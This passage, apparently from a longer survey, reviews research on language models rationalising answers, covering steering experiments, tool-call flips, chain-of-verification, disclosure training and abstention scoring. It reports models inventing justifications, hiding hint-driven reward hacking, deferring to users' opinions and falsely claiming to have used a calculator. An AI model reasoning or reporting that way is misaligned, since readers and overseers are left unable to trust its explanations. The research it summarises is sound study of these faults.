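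In the steering test, they took questions a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer at every token it wrote. A strong enough push flipped more than half of the answers. Some of these flips may have come from damage to the model, because even a strong push in a random direction can make it guess, and a guess between two options is wrong half the time. But pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than a random push of the same size for every model and task. The gap was widest for the largest model in each family, whose answers mostly stayed the same under random pushes.

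### What the models wrote after the flip

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the reasoning behind the flipped answers for false premises and for whether the answer followed. They distinguish three patterns:

- **Confabulation:** the model states something false, and the new answer follows from it. Told that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament, a steered Qwen model reversed this and concluded that Ada could have finished first.
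- **Non-entailment:** the premises are true, but the answer doesn't follow. Another response correctly worked out that a sports car is older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car is the newest.
- **Hallucination**, in a narrower sense than usual: the response has both faults. Told that a cardinal, a wren and a quail sit in that order, a Gemma model misdescribed what the clues say about the birds and then denied that the wren is second from the left.

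The paper mainly plots the shares against the strength of the push. It also gives exact counts for a random sample of 200 flipped answers, which GPT-5-mini classified twice.

| Pattern | First classification | Second classification |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 47 (23.5%) | 41 (20.5%) |
| Non-entailment | 40 (20%) | 35 (17.5%) |
| Both faults | 108 (54%) | 122 (61%) |
| Neither fault | 5 (2.5%) | 2 (1%) |

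The last row should be empty, because sound reasoning from true premises can't lead to a wrong answer. GPT-5-mini mislabelled the cases counted there, and it gave the same label both times to 163 of the 200 responses.

Only confabulation clearly meets the definition of a rationalisation. In non-entailment, the model didn't fit its reasoning to the answer, much as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same reasoning for two opposite questions but failed to reverse its Yes or No answer. Some of the responses with both faults may be failed attempts at a justification, but others are broken, including one that contains the word "choyevness". So about a fifth to a quarter of the sampled answers came with a clear rationalisation.

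Both faults became more common as the push got stronger. An earlier write-up of the project, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, excluded pushes strong enough to make many responses incoherent and covered only the larger Gemma model. Of 69 flipped answers about sport, 34 showed non-entailment and 31 showed confabulation. In one confabulation, the model wrote that De'Aaron Fox is a basketball player and that bicycle kicks are common in basketball, and concluded that he could plausibly have scored one.

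### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on two small models that do have training in long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a *tool*, an outside program such as a weather service, in response to a user's request. On both benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, a probe predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the first word of reasoning. The early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

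They then steered each model on 100 requests in each direction. These are the flip rates at the strongest setting:

| Model | Benchmark | Dropped a tool call | Added a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, though the lowest rate at full strength in its table is 11%. A direction taken from an unrelated true/false task flipped none of the decisions.

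A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only tool available was one for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it noted the same problem, decided that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original and put the change into one of six categories. Adding up the flips on which they agreed, across both models and benchmarks, gives this pattern:

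| Main change in the reasoning | Added a call (161 flips) | Dropped a call (88 flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts, settings or user wishes | 108 | 4 |
| Notes an obstacle and dismisses it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 |
| Argues smoothly for the new decision | 1 | 23 |
| Wavers between the two decisions | 4 | 32 |
| Hedges and rechecks much more | 0 | 29 |

How often the reasoning defends the flip therefore depends heavily on the direction. Invented support was common when a model added a call and rare when it dropped one. A likely reason is that a model has to name a tool and fill in its settings to make a call. If nothing suitable is available, it has to make something up, just as GPT-4 had to name a senator after answering "Yes". To drop a call, it only has to express doubt. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered Qwen3-4B objected that the user hadn't named a state, and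 it asked for more details. Before steering, it had made the call without raising this doubt.

These counts have two weaknesses. The instructions to GPT-5.4 and Claude identified the steered response, which may have influenced their judgements. Esakkiraja and colleagues counted a flip whenever a model's decision changed, whether or not the original was correct, so some flips may have been improvements.

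### Did steering change the answer or the facts?

Steering might have changed what the model stated about basketball, and the model might then have reasoned correctly from false claims. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* considers this unlikely when the answer flips from "implausible" to "plausible". A general tendency to deny things could make any sentence seem implausible, but to make Fox's bicycle kick plausible, the model needs a false claim that connects him with that particular move. The false claims in the results also involved many different sports. The paper concludes that the model plans its reasoning to support a predetermined answer.

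The published examples suggest that the model needs very little planning to produce these false justifications. It learned from the prompt's worked examples to name the athlete's sport first and then the sport the action belongs to. In all three confabulations shown, the athlete's sport is correct and only the claim about the action is false. Once the model has written that Fox plays basketball, a push towards "plausible" only has to make "basketball" more likely than "soccer" in the next sentence.

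Cox and colleagues also reply that if steering worked only by changing the reasoning, the reasoning should always support the new answer. In non-entailment cases, the premises stay true but the answer still changes, so steering must also affect the answer in some other way. This argument is convincing for those cases, but it doesn't show that the answer came first in the confabulations, where steering may have produced the false premise, which then produced the answer.

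Neither study can settle this, because both kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer. To test whether an answer chosen in advance shapes the reasoning, researchers would have to push once, before the first word, and then stop. The results for Qwen3-4B give some reason to think that the reasoning matters. The strongest push added a tool call in 62% of the When2Call cases with the model's thinking mode on, and in 29% with it off. If the decision had been final before the reasoning began, thinking should not have made it so much easier to change.

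When Cox and colleagues tried their method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, steering flipped only slightly more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on their written reasoning. The method may also have been unsuitable for this model, since Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because its design requires a different technique.

### Evidence without steering

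A steered model is in a state it might never reach by itself. Cox and colleagues argue that they hadn't merely broken the models, because random pushes had less effect and the confabulations were coherent. That answers part of the objection, but more than half of their sample had both faults, so steering evidently did some damage.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used hints, a more ordinary way to change answers. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked for cases where a model switched to the hinted option. The most effective hint was an earlier reply stating an answer, placed in the conversation as if the model had written it. The user then asked the model to explain its reasoning, which makes this setup very close to the answer-first format.

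Even among responses that did not mention the hint, a probe could predict before any reasoning whether the hint would change the answer, about as well as GPT-5 nano could from the complete reasoning. A model's unaltered internal state can therefore contain information about an answer's source before the model starts to justify the answer. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* also reports post-hoc reasoning in three model families, whose internal states show signs of how correct each option seems.

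### A first guess that reasoning can overturn

When a probe can predict a model's answer early, that answer may be only a good first guess, even without a hint. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* compares the model to a strong maths student who sees the answer at once but still writes out the steps and gives the answer they lead to. According to the paper, steering can show whether the early answer affects the final one.

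However, Cox and colleagues' own results support the objection. On the anachronisms, probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, yet flawed reasoning overturned 52% to 78% of the correct answers. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) proposes a way to separate a settled answer from one that a probe can merely read. For a yes/no question, it calculates

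$$\delta(\xi) = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi)$$

where ξ is the model's state at a given point in the text and S is the score that the model itself gives to each answer. The model has committed when this preference becomes stable. By this standard, an AUC of 0.99 before the reasoning doesn't show that the answer is settled, because it leaves open how the preference would respond to what comes next.

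Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured how often models changed their first answer after reasoning about questions on common sense, law-school logic and science. Ordinary chat models changed their answer in 25% of cases, reasoning models in 24%, and models trained to imitate the output of a stronger reasoning model in 65%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer doesn't prove rationalisation, because a model may have considered alternatives before returning to its first choice.

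In tests by Wan and colleagues, strong initial beliefs tended to survive the reasoning, and unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak. Reasoning can also change the answer and still be unfaithful, because it leaves out an important cause of that answer. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggested an answer in the prompt, some of the imitating models moved towards it step by step as they reasoned, without acknowledging the suggestion.

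### Harder problems and changing answers

The difficulty of a question partly determines whether an early answer survives. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared how well probes could predict the final answer with how well another model could infer it from the reasoning written so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could usually predict the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy began much closer to chance and improved gradually.

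The mismatch score compares how fast the two predictions improve, and is zero when they improve together. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty made less difference than it did for DeepSeek-R1.

Even on general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes dropped an answer that a probe had predicted with high confidence. Asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, it first favoured the output Python 2 would give, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

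In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three open models after each sentence and forced an answer. They used only problems on which reasoning had made a clear difference. Many responses contained one or more temporary answers. GPT-OSS-20B gave these an average probability of 0.69 before abandoning them. Then, often after a single sentence, the model switched to its final answer and kept it. Gemma 4 typically reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

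*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that difficulty had a similar effect on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reasoning models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, they explored wrong solutions before finding the right one. On the hardest, they found no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one.

After the final switch, models often wrote sentences that appeared to question or recheck the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested how much this text mattered by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the switch, the answer stayed the same 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they changed the numbers leading up to the switch. When they changed half of the later numbers, the answer stayed the same only 72% of the time, so the model could still revise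 an answer it had apparently settled on.

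## What reduces rationalisation and what helps readers catch it

A justification can be false, fail to support its answer, or misdescribe how the model reached it, and fixing one of these faults may not fix the others. Yu and colleagues note that a model may need to find evidence, correct a step or decline to answer, depending on the reasoning error, and that the accuracy of the final answer can't show which is needed. Reasoning before answering removed most of GPT-4's errors in 2023, but models can also fit their reasoning to an answer, so researchers have tried other approaches.

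### Checking each claim without the draft in view

Zhang and colleagues used the separate check to detect false claims, but a model can also use it to correct them. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method around this idea, with four steps:

1. The model drafts a response.
2. It writes questions that would test the claims in the draft.
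3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT is asked to list politicians born in New York and includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When it is then asked where each was born, it correctly answers Chicago and Boston. Its revised list leaves both out.

The third step works best if the draft is left out of the model's prompt, because a model tends to repeat false claims that appear there. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions of the method on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. The first two columns give the share of listed names that were correct, first for questions about people's professions and birthplaces, then for harder questions based on Wikipedia categories. The last column gives the share of claims in short biographies that an automatic fact-checker supported.

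| Method | Birthplaces | Categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 56% |
| Checks answered with the draft in view | 29% | 15% | 61% |
| Checks answered together, without the draft | 36% | 21% | Not reported |
| Each check answered alone | 32% | 22% | 64% |
| Each check answered alone, then compared with the draft in an extra step | Not reported | Not reported | 71% |

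Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks but accounted for only part of the gain. In the biographies, it added about 3 points, while the extra comparison added almost 8.

Some of the improvement came from deleting claims, including correct ones. In the best version for birthplaces, the average number of wrong names per response fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third of the right names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. The biographies lost a smaller share of their supported claims. Multiplying their scores by their average length gives about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported claims before the checks, and 8.8 and 3.5 afterwards.

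Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. This resembles GPT-4's ability to reject its own false claims about senators, but the 17% and 70% figures come from different tasks. To name a politician from New York, the model has to search through many people, while the check gives it the name and asks for one fact about that person. The check would be easier even if the draft had no influence.

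The wording of the check also matters. On the category questions, checking with open questions produced lists that were 22% correct, compared with 19% when checking with yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not the claim was true. This supports the suspicion that GPT-4 confirmed Willis Smith's Dartmouth degree partly because the question mentioned Dartmouth.

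Later tests show that checking can also spoil correct answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) applied Chain-of-Verification to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of difficult questions. The method corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and turned 7.5% of the right ones wrong. If those rates stay the same whatever the model's initial accuracy a, the change in accuracy is

$$0.408\,(1-a) - 0.075\,a$$

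This is positive only if a is below about 84%. A model that starts at 60% would gain about 12 points, and one that starts at 95% would lose about 5. The rates probably vary with question difficulty, but the calculation shows why checking every answer can make an already reliable model less accurate.

The method also depends on the model's ability to find its own mistakes. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) had small models write hints to themselves and then try again, which raised accuracy by an average of only 4.4%. Many of the hints were too general, illogical or empty.

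Checking each claim separately helps catch false claims, such as the factor 13. Because each check starts afresh, it also avoids the problem that a model grows more certain after its first false claim. Separate checks work less well when a list doesn't match the stated total. In the wrong count of months that begin with J, every month would pass its own check, and only a question about the total would expose the error. Separate checks can't detect an unfaithful explanation made up of true statements.

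### Getting models to take back their own mistakes

Users often don't ask for a check, so it would help if models withdrew false claims without prompting. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often three small chat models do this. They collected wrong answers to requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and kept only those that the model contradicted in separate checks. They then put each wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

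| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn: people by birthplace and profession | Wrong answers withdrawn: children of a named parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13% | 1.5% |

Models seldom withdrew answers, but 77% to 99% of the answers they did withdraw were wrong, depending on the model and the questions.

Yang and Jia considered two explanations for the low rates. A model might represent its answer as false and give it anyway, or represent it as true while writing it, despite having the information to reject it. They trained probes on true and false answers to other trivia and science questions, then applied them to the model's internal state just after it had answered. The probes were poor at separating the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers a model would withdraw. This favours the second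 explanation and counts against calling these errors lies, since the models' internal states mostly didn't mark the wrong answers as false.

Yang and Jia then steered the models towards "false" or "true" at the last token of the answer. Steering towards "false" made the models withdraw more than 70% of their answers, and steering towards "true" reduced withdrawals almost to zero. Unlike Cox and colleagues, they steered only once, after the answer was complete, so the change in what followed must have come from how the model represented the text up to that point.

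Steering of this kind isn't a remedy, because the 70% includes correct answers, but it shows one reason why models don't correct themselves. Without steering, Llama stopped writing straight after the name 74% of the time on the birthplace questions, which left no room for a correction. When steered towards "false", it almost never stopped there, and it often added details, such as the person's birthplace, that exposed the mistake. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen almost always kept writing and still withdrew only 11% of its wrong answers.

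Training works better than steering because it can teach a model to treat right and wrong answers differently. Yang and Jia trained models to withdraw wrong answers and stand by right ones, and the models also did so on new questions of the same kind. The training seems to have worked by making the models' internal signal of truth more accurate. It is unknown whether the training would carry over to questions about prime numbers or flight lists.

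Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves with phrases like "Wait, no". Some ordinary models do this too. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analysed 146 episodes in which Llama 3.3 70B went off topic, interrupted itself and returned to the question. Activity in features associated with backtracking began to rise shortly before the model wrote the correction. However, Scalena and colleagues found that much of the apparent rechecking in reasoning models came after the answer had settled and had little effect on it.

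A model that withdraws a claim still leaves the false text in its context, where it can influence what comes next. *Reviser* (2026) describes small experimental models that can move a cursor through their text and delete words. After training on self-correction, they used deletion in 93% to 97% of their outputs, about three times per hundred new tokens. When researchers inserted a repetition that looked accidental, the models were more than 80% likely to delete it at once. But these are small slips in wording, and the most frequently deleted tokens were commas and words like "the". To prevent rationalisation this way, a model would have to delete a wrong "No" before inventing factors to support it.

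### Training models to disclose what influenced them

Researchers usually study unfaithful explanations by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model's answer changes to A, the hint caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to mention in its reasoning when a hint influenced its answer. They found cases where a hint had led the model to a wrong answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to edit the reasoning so that it stated the hint's influence, and trained the model on the edited versions. They call this *verbalization fine-tuning*.

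One of the two hints used in this training closely resembles the answer-first format. The researchers force the model to start with a wrong answer, then ask it to reason without being swayed by that answer. The model learns from edited reasoning that openly describes the influence of the answer it has already given. In one example, a legal question about a state's trade boycott, the edited reasoning gives the "earlier indication toward option B" as the reason for choosing B.

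The researchers then made the problem much worse on purpose. They gave the model further training in which it earned a reward for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. Without the earlier fine-tuning, a model in this situation produces reasoning that "rationalizes why A is correct", as Siegel and Turpin put it in a post about the work. To measure the result, Turpin and colleagues calculated the share of all responses that followed a hint without admitting it:

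$$\text{undisclosed share} = (1 - \text{disclosure rate}) \times \text{share of answers that follow the hint}$$

The table gives averages for the five hints that were not used in fine-tuning. One version of the model, included for comparison, had training meant to make it ignore hints.

| Training before the rewards | Undisclosed share before the rewards | Undisclosed share after the rewards | Disclosure rate after the rewards |
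|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 88% | 11% |
| To ignore hints | 2.5% | 99% | 1% |
| To disclose hints | 6% | 6% | 94% |

The widely quoted fall from 88% to 6% compares two models after the same harmful training, and doesn't mean that the model became more accurate. By the end of that training, all three versions followed the hint more than 99% of the time, so the version trained to disclose still gave the wrong answer but admitted why. Before the model was rewarded for following hints, disclosure training reduced the share of answers that followed a hint without disclosing it only from 9% to 6%. Training the model to ignore hints worked better at that stage, but the benefit disappeared once following hints was rewarded.

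A model could also score well by always saying that the hint changed its answer. Before it was trained on the rewards, the model avoided a false admission in 97% of the cases where the hint had no effect. After long training, it mentioned the hint almost every time. This was usually accurate, because the hint by then decided nearly every answer, but the admissions were less informative. Many noted only that there was a hint, without saying what the model would otherwise have answered.

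Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, penalise false admissions as well as missing ones. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the hint, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is correct:

$$F = \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\big]$$

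Here g is the simulator, x<sub>o</sub>, r<sub>o</sub> and y<sub>o</sub> are the original question, reasoning and answer, and x<sub>c</sub> and y<sub>c</sub> are the changed question and the model's answer to it. F is 1 if the simulator's prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it until the simulator predicts correctly, up to a limit of ten attempts. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

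In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and says she thinks the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted her opinion, argued that eating the donut was minor, and answered no. Without her opinion in the prompt, it answered yes. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered no. The model deferred to her both times, but a reader could tell this only from the explanation it gave after training.

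The reported gain of 35 "accuracy points" is not a gain in ordinary accuracy. Hase and Potts measure how well the simulator detects a hint's influence with the *G-mean*:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly does not flag. On one set of questions, the hints used in training changed 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers. A simulator that never flagged an answer would be right 65% of the time on that set, but its G-mean would be zero. Across four other sets of questions, training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points. On simple logical inferences, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

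Asking models to be honest helped much less than training them. Describing the test in the prompt helped somewhat, but the trained version of Qwen3-235B scored 25 points higher than the untrained version did with the best prompt. Giving GPT-OSS-120B more reasoning effort made little difference.

The training generalised to new hints of a similar kind, but barely to hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

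Hase and Potts also tried the method without hints, using related questions that a model had written, for example by changing "most" to "least". These are closer to the reversed questions of Arcuschin and colleagues. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions the gain came from the model's more consistent answers, not from better explanations. There was no gain on a test of general knowledge.

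Disclosure training works well when researchers know the hidden influence and can remove it to see what changes. It is much less effective for influences that nobody has put into the prompt, such as a tendency to answer Yes or to call numbers composite. No one has shown that it would lead a model to say that it adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a last digit.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

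A model that answers "I don't know" when asked whether 9677 is prime has no wrong answer to justify. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for that answer, so on those nine a model that guesses will score at least as well as one that abstains.

The paper proposes to put the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated level of confidence. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to score

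$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

for answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with 80% confidence can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. (The original paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but this is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

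*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this proposal on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the results without a scoring rule in the prompt. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

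| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with the safeguard | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but lowered its accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero, where each model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

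Stating the rule didn't by itself make the models cautious enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better replying "I don't know" to everything.

This proposal addresses rationalisation indirectly. It discourages wrong guesses, and so the false justifications that would follow them, but it doesn't grade the justifications themselves. A model that is confident and wrong can still support its answer with invented facts, and it will get the same score as if it had given no reasons.

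Comparing two answers would also miss errors that a model repeats. For example, GPT-4 would probably have called most of the same primes composite both times. By contrast, abstaining may be a good response to the obscure comparisons that Arcuschin and colleagues used, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself least often in the setting where it declined to answer most often.

### Code and search tools

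A model can answer many of the questions in these tests by running code. A few lines can divide 9677 by every prime up to 97, follow every flight from city B, or pick out the states with an r in their names. The result doesn't depend on what the model would have guessed. If the model runs the code before it answers, it can report a real factor of 9677 or report that it has none.

A program can also count the entries in a list to check whether they match the number given, as one did for Shi and colleagues' lists of shapes. Code can't help if the list itself is wrong, or if the model copies a flight incorrectly into the program.

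In the tests by Dhuliawala and colleagues, 62% of the biographical claims made by PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches the web, were supported. That was a lower share than for Llama 65B with the best version of the checks. But PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts. A model is unlikely to have learned such facts well enough to check them itself, so biographies that include them need a search.

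Outside documents can also help a model revise a draft. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* compared Chain-of-Verification with RARR, a method that looks for evidence before it revises. RARR corrected 47.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and made 4.5% of its right answers wrong, which was better than Chain-of-Verification on both measures. RARR's advantage came from algebra problems, while the two methods corrected about the same share of errors on questions about facts in Wikipedia. Something other than the documents, such as how RARR revises a draft, may therefore explain part of the difference.

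A search that finds nothing doesn't always show that the answer is no. Yu and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a supplied document has to support the answer from open questions about the world. A flight from K to G that is missing from a complete list doesn't exist, but a search that finds no senator from North Carolina who went to Princeton may have missed one, such as David Stone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that search doesn't help with miscounted letters, and that when it fails to settle a question, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

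Tools also help only if the model uses them. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator when it had none, and Esakkiraja and colleagues could steer models into dropping or adding tool calls. A reader who wants to rely on a calculation needs to see the code and output from the program itself, not just the model's mention of them.

### What readers notice

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

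A detailed rationalisation is therefore more harmful than a wrong answer with no explanation. For instance, GPT-4's answer about John P. Hale included correct details that had no bearing on whether he had attended the University of Pennsylvania.

Steyvers and colleagues also reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities. People then estimated the models' accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rewording should help when the model is unsure, but less in cases like the questions about primes, where GPT-4 seems to have given the wrong answer a high probability.

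In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Kim and colleagues studied more directly what makes people rely on wrong answers. They first watched people think aloud while answering factual questions with a model's help, to see which features of a response mattered to them. In a controlled experiment with 308 participants, they then found that adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation was inconsistent.

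A visible contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer helps readers notice an error, but rationalisation tends to remove it. For example, if a model calculates 24 but answers 48, it hasn't fitted its reasoning to the answer, and a careful reader can see that something is wrong. But if it claims that 9677 is 13 × 745, the reason agrees with the answer, and the reader has to do the multiplication to find the error. Checking a false justification for internal contradictions therefore reveals less the better it fits the answer.

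Readers can check for contradictions by asking again in a new conversation. They can ask an open question about a doubtful fact, or reverse a comparison. If they suggested an answer the first time, they can suggest a different one and see whether the reasons change to fit it.
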